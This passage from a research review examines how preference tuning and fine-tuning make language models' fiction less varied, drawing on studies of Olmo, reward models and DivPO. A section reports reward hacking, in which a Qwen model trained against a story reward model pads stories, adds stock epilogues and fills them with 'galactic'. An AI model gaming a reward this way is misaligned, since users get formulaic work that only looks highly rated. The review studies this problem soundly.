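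Kirk and colleagues also froze 80 per cent of the model's layers to save computing power, which limited the distributions the model could reach. But according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, such limits should cause the most trouble when β is small, so they don't explain the reversal either. Kirk and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations.

The experiment covers one model, one kind of short text and four values of β, so it doesn't refute the mathematics or show what would happen with stories. But it means a developer can't count on a heavier penalty to bring back variety, even if they accept lower quality.

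### How much of the loss is the removal of bad stories

Some of the narrowing is an improvement, because a model that stops writing bad stories will have a narrower range. The base model in Shypula and colleagues' tests wrote very varied stories, but many of them were poor.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the loss of diversity among all outputs and then among correct outputs only. The loss that remained among correct outputs was real narrowing, and the rest came from having fewer mistakes. Real narrowing made up 83 per cent of the loss on a test of following instructions about format, between 57 and 64 per cent on the mathematics tasks, and 38 per cent and less than 10 per cent on two sets of programming problems. They conclude that both sides of the argument are right, in proportions that depend on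 the task.

Nobody can run the same test on fiction, because no program can mark a story as correct, and the Olmo 3 results on WritingPrompts fit either explanation. An LLM judge preferred the finished models to the base model in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, while the average embedding distance between their stories fell from 0.54 to about 0.20.

The formula for the best solution suggests that removing bad stories doesn't require a small β. Suppose an incoherent story scores three points below a good one, so that raters prefer the good one 95 per cent of the time. At a β of 1, tuning makes the incoherent story 20 times rarer relative to the good one, but changes the relative frequency of two good stories 0.2 points apart by a factor of only 1.2. At a β of 0.1, the incoherent story becomes about 10 trillion times rarer, an improvement no reader would notice, while the factor for the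 two good stories rises to 7.4. Lowering β therefore mostly affects how often good stories appear relative to each other. This argument assumes that the reward model scores stories accurately and that training reaches its target, and Kirk and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

Human writing is better evidence that good stories don't have to be alike. Even the popular forum stories in Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison were far more varied than the models'.

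## Which training stages make stories alike

Preference tuning is the training stage with the clearest theoretical reason to narrow a model's output, but another stage may reduce variety more. To compare the stages, researchers need a copy of the model from the end of each one. Few developers release such copies, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models, especially the Olmo family.

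### Early evidence from summaries

Kirk and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons, using a LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 120,000 posts and their summaries. They made a second version by training the first further with RLHF, using a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons.

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. They also beat human summaries more often when GPT-4 judged quality. A third measure of variety, based on contradictions between texts, showed no meaningful difference between the two versions.

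The loss of variety across different posts was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries per post from the unchanged SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Across posts, these summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's ordinary ones, or more so. Selecting for high reward therefore can't fully explain why the RLHF model lost across-prompt diversity, and the training itself must have contributed.

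The experiment compared RLHF with SFT but did not include the base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. It is also weak evidence about fiction because a summary, unlike a story, has to repeat what a post says. In initial tests on general instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected this was because their measures suit short texts and the RLHF models wrote longer answers. Extrapolating from the summary results, they still suggested that SFT might be the better choice for uses such as story generation.

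### Stories from each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, one of which was to write 16 stories for each of 500 prompts from WritingPrompts. Olmo 3 comes in an Instruct line, which answers straight away, and a Think line, which writes out its reasoning first. The Olmo team also made several RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

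The table gives the results for stories. The effective number is the Vendi score, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the comparisons with the base model's stories.

| Version | Average embedding distance | Effective number of stories out of 16 | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, finished | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
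| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, general tasks | 0.523 | 6.7 | 53.6% |

In both lines, most of the loss of variety came at SFT, which removed 56 per cent of the base model's embedding distance in the Think line and 49 per cent in the Instruct line. DPO removed a further 6 and 9 per cent, and the last stage removed 1 and 4 per cent. Most of the measured gain in quality also came at SFT. However, a model that already beats the base model 97 times in 100 has little room to improve on this test, so the test may understate how much DPO improved the stories.

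As in Guo and colleagues' tests, the stories' wording became more varied as their meanings converged. Length-corrected distinct-n rose from 0.23 for the base model to about 0.80 for the finished models.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories won only about half of the comparisons. None of these models trained on a reward for good fiction, so training was unlikely to change their stories much. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the general RL-Zero model won 77 per cent of comparisons with the base model, but its average embedding distance fell from 0.319 to 0.155. Skipping SFT and DPO therefore doesn't guarantee variety on tasks where the reward changes the answers.

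Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think model's stories were alike because its reasoning produced the same plan each time. When they made the model skip its reasoning, the embedding distance between its stories rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, and the win rate fell by four points. Planning may make the stories more alike, but most of the loss of variety remained without it.

Across all 15 tasks, the Think line lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity at SFT and 4 per cent at DPO, while the Instruct line lost 38 per cent at SFT and 23 per cent at DPO. Both lines used the same methods, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. The example answers for Think came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from a broader mix.

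This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model, so its figure reflects two rounds of training. For stories, the second round raised the embedding distance from 0.240 to 0.276, recovering only about an eighth of the loss. The broader mix may also be less varied than it seems, because the Olmo team replaced the older models' answers in it with answers from GPT-4.1.

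### Tests in which preference tuning costs more

The stages rank differently in older models. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tested 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo and OLMo 2 on 53 story prompts from WritingPrompts, with 50 stories for each prompt. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, but DPO reduced it much more, especially on measures that compare the models' stories with human ones. The final reinforcement learning stage had little effect. The Tülu models in Shypula and colleagues' experiment also lost more variety at DPO than at SFT.

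How the base model is prompted may explain part of the disagreement. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that base models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story, so they gave every model the first 20 tokens of a human story to continue. Without such an opening, a base model might respond to the same prompt with a story, a forum comment or a list of writing tips. SFT would then appear to remove a lot of variety when it teaches the model to write only stories. An opening removes much of this unwanted variety before the models are compared.

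The openings also added some variety, because each of the 50 stories for a prompt began with a different one. The models differ both in their training data and in how the researchers tested them, and these studies can't show how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

The format of the prompt also affects how varied the stories are. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template, with special markers for the user's turn and the model's reply. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the same trained models the same story prompts with and without this template, and the stories were less varied with it. A study that gives the base model plain text and the tuned models a chat template therefore measures the combined effect of the template and training.

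Other evidence comes from tasks besides fiction. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten short responses to each of 300 general prompts from every training stage of OLMo 2 7B. They then had a base model predict each response given the others, because similar responses make one another easier to predict. Their diversity score, which also accounts for how plausible the responses are, fell at SFT, at DPO and again at the final reinforcement learning stage.

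West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with tuned versions, including Tülu models from different training stages, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models gave 7 far too often. Among them, the SFT-only version came closest to an even spread. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing bias, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' number task.

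West and Potts also held a small poetry contest with human judges. The base models wrote the most original poems in every case, while the tuned models tended to give up originality for pleasantness. The contest supports the case for base models but doesn't measure variety directly, since a set of original poems could still resemble one another.

The ranking of stages may also depend on what researchers count as variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. For example, a model writing stories about a dog on the moon could give many possible next words similar probabilities throughout, yet end every story with the dog coming home.

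### Continuations of human stories

Embedding distance shows that stories have become more alike but not in what respect. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines three features separately. The researchers gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the openings of human stories and compared their continuations with the original text. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 by writers recruited for workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. Each opening contained between 40 and 90 per cent of the story, and each version wrote five continuations.

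The researchers measured:

- **Changes of topic.** They used embeddings to calculate how far each sentence lay from the one before, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. A story that dwells on one subject and then leaps to another scores higher than a story that moves in equal steps.
- **Emotion.** A classifier picked the main emotion in each sentence. The researchers tracked conflict, surprise or curiosity, and neutral sentences.
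- **Style.** They used embeddings that represent style rather than content to measure how much the style varied between stories and how far it was from human style.

These are the results for topic and style with the *New Yorker* stories:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
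| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The topic changes became more even at SFT and again at DPO, and the last stage made little difference. The finished model's average step between topics was slightly larger than in the human text, but its steps were more alike in size.

The base model's continuations were more emotional than the human ones, while the finished model's were less so. About 47 per cent of sentences in the base model's continuations expressed conflict, compared with 20 per cent in the human ones and 7.5 per cent in the finished model's. Surprise and curiosity fell from 33 per cent in the base model to 13 per cent in the finished model, against 21 per cent in the human text. Neutral sentences rose from 13 to 45 per cent, against 29 per cent in the human text.

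The base model was plainly too dramatic, so toning it down could be seen as an improvement, but Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that post-training took the drama well below the human level. That is true of Olmo, but their results for other models are less clear-cut. In the human endings of the *New Yorker* stories, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41 per cent of sentences. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figure fell from 67.6 per cent in the base version to 38.9 per cent in the tuned version, close to the human level. Tuned versions of Llama and Gemma were somewhat lower, at 35.3 and 32.8 per cent, but still far above the finished Olmo model, at about 20 per cent.

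The topic and emotion measures describe what happens within a story. Less contrast within stories doesn't necessarily mean less variety between them, since a set of calm, evenly paced stories could still have very different plots. The style measure is more relevant to variety between stories, and the training stage that affects it more depends on which stories one compares.

SFT removed most of the variation in style between continuations of different stories. The base model's style had varied six times as much as that of the human writers, and after SFT it varied slightly less than theirs. DPO had the larger effect on variation among the five continuations of the same opening. SFT left 83 per cent of the base model's variation, and about 40 per cent remained after DPO. This second result, on within-prompt diversity, agrees with Peeperkorn and colleagues, who also gave their models human-written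 openings. Some of the change at SFT may come from the format, because the researchers sent plain text to the base model and used a chat template for the others.

The style of the model's continuations also came to depend less on the kind of story it was given. The human authors' styles differed greatly between *The New Yorker* and the two other sources, with a distance of up to 0.61. In the finished model's continuations, no two sources were more than 0.01 apart, so half of a literary story would get an ending in much the same style as half of an amateur one. Literary fiction changed the most, because the amateur stories were already closer to the model's usual style. Li, Zhu and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they noticed the difference or minded it.

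### Whether fine-tuning has to narrow a model

Some of these tests found large losses of variety at SFT, which is puzzling at first because SFT only imitates examples and doesn't maximize a reward. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model and that, with enough examples, a model's variety approaches that of the data, whether it started out too narrow or too varied.

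They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. A more general version uses their average similarity. If $C(p)$ is the collision probability of the people or programs that produced the examples and $C(q)$ is that of the model, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

SFT is designed to make the KL divergence on the right small. If the divergence falls to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

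Skobelev and colleagues tested the idea on four small chat models, which they trained on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four models gave matching answers about 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough training, all four were close to the human rate on all three surveys. They repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems. Some models started out more varied than the human programmers and others less varied, and both groups moved towards the human level.

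If this carries over to fiction, a model that learns from other tuned models' answers, as Olmo 3 does, would pick up their narrow range of stories. The loss of variety would then show up at SFT, even if another developer's preference tuning had caused it. Training on stories by many human authors should preserve more variety.

None of these experiments tests this with stories. Fiction is harder than a survey because a story prompt usually comes with a single example, while thousands of people answer the same survey question, so a model can learn from the data how much the answers should vary. The guarantee also weakens quickly as texts get longer. A model whose divergence from the data is only 0.01 per token would have a total divergence of 5 over a 500-token story. The formula would then allow two collision probabilities to differ by up to 2.2, but they can never differ by more than 1, so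 it would guarantee nothing about the variety of such stories.

### The lighthouse keeper

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) gives the clearest example of a shared habit. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories by sending five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3.

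At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. The words are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the occupations keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor, and the setting lighthouse. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories, and 56 per cent of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Only 0.09 per cent of 272,600 human stories from the WritingPrompts forum mentioned a lighthouse.

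The models' stories share the lighthouse setting more than the keeper's name. Of the three names, Gemini used Elias most often, GPT used Mara and Olmo used Elara, while Claude rarely used any of them. The figure of 88.3 per cent therefore reflects both the settings and occupations common to the models and the tendencies of each one.

Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's training data for the source. The table shows how often three of the words occur per million words of text. The last column covers only Olmo's stories, because the training data is Olmo's.

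| Word | Published novels | Fiction in the base model's data | Stories in the post-training data | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or web fiction, but not common enough to explain how often the model uses them. Olmo writes "Elara" about 60 times as often as the post-training stories do, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often. Fewer than 4 per cent of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. Many of the others are fan fiction, and some are crude or sexual.

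The share of stories with at least one of the words rises from 3.0 per cent in the SFT data to 8.0 per cent in the DPO data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. This fits the idea that the later stages taught the model its habit, but it is only a correlation. Most of these stories are in the SFT data, which has 2,092 of them compared with 548 in the DPO data.

The DPO figure also covers only the chosen stories, and Hamilton and Mimno didn't report the rate among the rejected ones. DPO would do little to promote a name that is equally common in both, but if Elara appeared mostly in the chosen stories, even a few hundred pairs might have a large effect. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores for its own attempts, so it's even less clear how the stories in that dataset would teach it these words.

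The share could also rise because the later stages use a different mix of requests, or more text from models that already used the 11 words often. The SFT stories come mostly from WildChat, where many users asked for particular characters from games and cartoons. Only 2.6 per cent of the WildChat-derived stories contain one of the words, compared with 20.4 per cent in one dataset of instructions with several constraints. The later stages use much less of the WildChat material.

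The mix of requests also complicates the comparison with Olmo's own stories. A request for a scene between two video-game characters is unlikely to produce a lighthouse keeper called Elara, so the model may have learned these words mainly from the few examples in which the user left everything open. If so, the words would be far more common in answers to "Write a story" than in post-training stories in general, and their frequency might explain more of Olmo's use of them than it seems to. Hamilton and Mimno didn't separate open requests from specific ones.

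Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave gentle stories about clockmakers and lighthouses as a safe choice, but they leave this for later work. The most direct test would be to remove the roughly 3,000 stories from the data, repeat the post-training and see whether the model still writes about lighthouses. They didn't retrain a model. A much easier check would be to send "Write a story" to the public versions of Olmo 3 from before and after DPO, and compare how often lighthouses appear in the stories.

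## Whose taste the training signal carries

In preference tuning, the reward predicts which output a judge would choose, so the model learns that judge's taste. OpenAI hired contractors to rank InstructGPT's outputs, while the Olmo team had GPT-4.1 pick the winner in many of Olmo 3's preference pairs. To build rewards specifically for fiction, researchers have also used votes on a writing forum and corrections by professional writers. These sources often disagree about which of two stories is better.

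### Votes on a writing forum

On the WritingPrompts forum, many people write stories for the same prompt, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs these human-written stories and uses the votes to label one in each pair the winner and the other the loser.

Raw vote counts are misleading because a story that appears early is visible for longer and so collects more votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair of stories only if the winner appeared after the loser. They also required at least ten upvotes for each story and a clear gap in upvotes between them. The longer story won in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, and without a correction for length, the reward model mostly picked the longer story. They therefore removed pairs until shorter stories won as often as longer ones, which left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.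 Small reward models trained on less carefully filtered votes did worse on the test, even with at least nine times as many pairs.

The best reward models trained on these pairs identified the more popular story 78 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge without such training, was right 73 per cent of the time, and small open models were right between 56 and 60 per cent of the time.

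But preference tuning needs scores for a model's own stories, and the reward model did much worse on these. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst of each set. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they chose the one picked as best 57 per cent of the time and the other 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

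A result of 57 to 41 is close, considering that these stories had the highest and lowest scores out of 64. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of only a third of a point. Either the crowd workers found the stories about equally good, or the reward model couldn't predict which ones they would like. In both cases, making the high-scoring stories far more common would reduce variety and improve quality only a little.

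Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the forum pairs and found that the popular stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while the less popular ones tended to be dry or confusing. So the votes favour what works on a forum, where a joke can succeed within 500 words, but they don't obviously favour the most predictable story. Reddit's users are also more often male, educated and middle-aged than the general public, and people upvote partly for social reasons. A quiet story with an unresolved ending might get few votes even if it suited other readers.

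### Corrections by professional writers

An editor can improve a dull story, whereas a rater comparing two dull stories can only pick the better one. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written passages of fiction and non-fiction that professional writers had edited, making about eight changes to each. The edited version of each passage is treated as the preferred one, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10.

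The researchers tested their best reward model on five existing collections of judgments about writing. Its accuracy averaged 74.3 per cent, compared with 60.5 for a leading general-purpose reward model and 40.9 for GPT-4o, but its results varied widely. It scored 99.8 per cent on one collection that pairs AI text with human text. A model can evidently do well on that collection just by recognising AI writing, since a commercial AI-text detector scored 100. On pairs in which people wrote both passages, the reward model scored 67.3 per cent.

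A reward model that learned from professional editors could barely predict votes on LM Arena, a site where ordinary users compare chatbots' answers. It scored 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The votes may be noisy, since no other model reached 60 per cent either.

The reward model was much better at predicting the preferences of other professional writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 100 drafts and 20 edited versions of each. Nine experienced writers then ranked the original draft, a random edited version and the edited version with the highest reward. Their average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, with 1 the best. Writers agreed with the reward model 55 per cent of the time when two texts had rewards within half a point of each other, and 80 per cent of the time when the gap was more than three points.

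The main limit of this method for fiction is that editors work on a finished passage. They can cut a cliché or a needless explanation, but they would rarely replace the plot, and a passage of 150 to 400 words has little plot to replace. A model tuned on such edits might describe the dog and the robot in fresher language but still have them become friends every time.

The edits also taught the reward model little about excellent human writing. To compensate, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each with an automatic score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, each with a score of 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models working from short prompts median scores of 4.8 to 6.6. This gap partly reflects the training scores, which the researchers assigned on the assumption that prizes and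 publication indicate quality.

### Language models as judges

LLM judges are cheap enough to compare stories by the hundred thousand, but they are poor at matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and collaborators, tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers had screened out texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators had rated the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. The 14 LLM judges agreed with the annotators 53.9 per cent of the time on average, and four reward models of the usual kind 52.7 per cent. (Two of those four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error, so the second average may be slightly off.)

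Three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging did better, with an average of 67 per cent in English and a best score of 81.8. But Fein and colleagues found that reasoning lowered their models' accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. Those models had trained on votes from the forum that supplied the test, so reasoning may have been less useful to them.

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that ordinary reward models mainly learn to detect mistakes. If that is right, their scores are useful early in training, when many stories are incoherent. Once the language model writes competently, the differences between its stories' scores are close to arbitrary, but training still amplifies them.

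LLM judges are also biased towards AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge that wasn't told who wrote each story gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, creativity and several other qualities. Its scores differed significantly from human raters' scores on all 11 qualities in the study. GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5 per cent of the time on the editing study's set of AI and human pairs.

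Ornate language can mislead these judges too. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the German researcher Christoph Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain and asked OpenAI's models to rate increasingly far-fetched variations. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave high marks for literary quality to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Surge AI reports that the automatic grader of EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test, ranked a story crammed with literary devices above one that several human judges had unanimously preferred. Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

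LLM judges still have some use, because they can probably tell a coherent story from an incoherent one. That may be most of what they had to do when they preferred the tuned Olmo models to the base model 97 per cent of the time. Choosing between two competent stories is harder, and that is the task that matters for preference tuning on fiction.

### Trained writers and general readers

Human readers don't share a single taste either. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages for each author. In another version, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of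 GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows the share of comparisons that the AI passage won, converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
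| Prompted model, better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The odds ratios (0.13 for the first figure and 5.42 for the 70 per cent) look more extreme because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds.

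The prompted models were ordinary commercial ones that had already been through post-training. General readers preferred their writing to that of trained writers, which is evidence in favour of tuned models. A developer who wants to please most customers could reasonably follow these readers and ignore the experts. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) offers more direct support for training on story preferences. Its reward model matched human judgments of creativity 68 per cent of the time, and a model trained against that reward beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall story quality.

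But the general readers barely agreed with one another. Their agreement on the quality of prompted passages was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. The 57 per cent therefore averages the choices of people with very different opinions. Preference tuning on those choices could exaggerate this slight majority preference, as in the example of the warm and bleak endings.

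Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, looked at the reasons readers gave in what appears to be the same experiment, with a smaller group of 131 general readers. The general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and whether imagery and sentence structure served the meaning. The general readers' preference for text that is easy to follow resembles the typicality bias that may push tuned models towards familiar text. Readers may enjoy such writing and still find it tacky. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) cites a study in which people preferred AI poems because they were more straightforward and accessible, but in its own experiment readers perceived AI texts as kitsch.

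After supervised fine-tuning on books, without preference tuning, the trained writers switched to preferring the model's passages. An AI-text detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers were less likely to choose more detectable passages, and clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this association. Much of what they disliked therefore seems to have been a default style that fine-tuning on one author can remove.

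The experiment tests style much better than storytelling. The instructions described in detail what should happen in each passage, so the models didn't have to invent a plot. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the experiment can't show how varied its output would be. The human writers may not have been at their best because they were imitating other people. The AI models are also old now.

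Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. According to the genre breakdown in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a blog post, Claude's version clearly won only for science writing, with 65 per cent. But it got 50 per cent for literary fiction, 49 for fantasy and 44 for historical fiction. The quiz had only one passage per genre, so these differences may reflect the chosen passages more than the genres.

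### How models exploit a reward for stories

A reward model learns which features tend to appear in the stories raters prefer. Skilled writers use striking metaphors, for example, so the model can predict many of the raters' choices correctly by giving stories with metaphors higher scores. This works as long as the stories resemble those in its training data. But preference tuning then produces stories with more and more metaphors, well beyond anything the raters saw, and the reward keeps rising after readers would have lost patience, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

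In the best-documented case in fiction, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used LitBench's reward model to train a recent Qwen model on 12,414 forum prompts (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). At each of 200 steps, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and training made the stories that scored above the average for their prompt more probable.

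The reward rose throughout, but the model's score on EQ-Bench fell from a peak of 58.9 out of 100 to 54.8. The stories also suffered a severe loss of diversity across prompts. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", although the test used 971 different prompts from outside the training set. The model writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of this reasoning that named the WritingPrompts forum rose from 1 to 59 per cent. The reward model didn't score the reasoning, but training on one forum's votes seems to have made the model's planning refer to that forum too.

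In a parallel run, Baldo and colleagues had another language model look through the stories every five steps for tricks that the reward model seemed to reward. It found 15, including:

- stories of more than 2,000 words that carry on long after the natural ending
- sentimental epilogues that repeat the theme
- opponents who abandon their views after one short speech
- a late revelation that the hero's harmful act secretly saved many lives
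- a line from the prompt that returns again and again as a refrain

The stories were excessively long even though Fein and colleagues had balanced long and short winners. They had also excluded stories of more than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so the reward model had never trained on stories as long as these, and its scores for them may have meant very little.

Each trick became a penalty, and an LLM judge checked every new story for it. The reward in this run was

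$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the original reward, $h_j$ is 1 if the story uses trick $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. So a story with three of the tricks lost 1.5 points. The benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they look because they come from an LLM judge, and Surge AI found that EQ-Bench's grader favors piles of literary devices. GLM 5.2 also both proposed the penalties and graded the stories. Baldo and colleagues checked their results with two other judges, but only for their other task, clinical counselling. The spread of "galactic" doesn't depend on any judge, though, and the word is out of place in a story about a lighthouse.

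Correcting the reward model afterwards may not solve the problem. In the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 training pairs in which the reply that used a known trick was marked as the worse one. The language model then learned mostly new tricks, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell.

Other writing models show similar habits. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that training against an ordinary reward model made responses about 50 per cent longer than those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning, with more than three times as much text explaining or praising the model's own work. A version trained with a reward model that writes out a judgment produced responses only 3 per cent longer than the fine-tuned model's, with less than half as much self-explanation.

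### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI has promoted its models' creative writing more than once. According to a newsletter article by Purohit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that an unreleased model was good at creative writing. He said it was the first time he had been "really struck" by something an AI had written, and shared the prompt, which asked for a metafictional story about AI and grief. OpenAI later presented GPT-5 as its most capable writing collaborator, according to Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT-5's creative writing features to the test*. Both claims are about results, so a user can't learn from them whose judgments of fiction went into the training.

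Some Chinese developers have disclosed more about their general method. Baldo and colleagues cite technical reports by DeepSeek and by Moonshot's Kimi team as examples of rewards based on rubrics, in which an LLM judge checks each response against a written list of criteria. A rubric makes part of the taste explicit, since anyone who reads it can see whether it includes a surprising plot or a resolved conflict. But it covers only the qualities its writers thought to include, and the judge still decides which stories have them.

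## Preference data and losses that favour rare good stories

As long as the reward scores one story at a time, a rare plot that readers like as much as a common one will tend to stay rare after preference tuning, so a better judge alone wouldn't make a model's stories more varied. Several groups have tried to correct this while keeping DPO, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected stories. Some change which stories go into the pairs, and others change how much each pair counts.

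### Choosing the rarest good story

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which changes how preference pairs are selected. As usual, the model writes a pool of stories for one prompt, and a reward model scores each of them. Ordinary DPO would then pair the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead takes a group of high-scoring stories and a group of low-scoring ones. It uses the rarest story in the high-scoring group as the chosen example and the most common story in the low-scoring group as the rejected one.

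The setting ρ controls the size of the groups. A story counts as good if its score is in the top ρ per cent of the pool's score range, and as poor if it is in the bottom ρ per cent. The simplest measure of rarity is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is high for stories the model is unlikely to write. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried counting how common a story's words were in the pool, and asking a larger model to pick the most and least unusual stories.

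Suppose that a model writes these six stories for the dog prompt, and that rarity is the average of $-\log$ probability over a story's tokens:

| Story | Reward | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| The dog befriends a robot | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| The dog obeys a robot | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| The dog buries a robot | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| The dog betrays a robot | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| The dog wakes up and it was all a dream | 2.5 | 0.9 |
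| The text breaks down into fragments | 1.0 | 3.4 |

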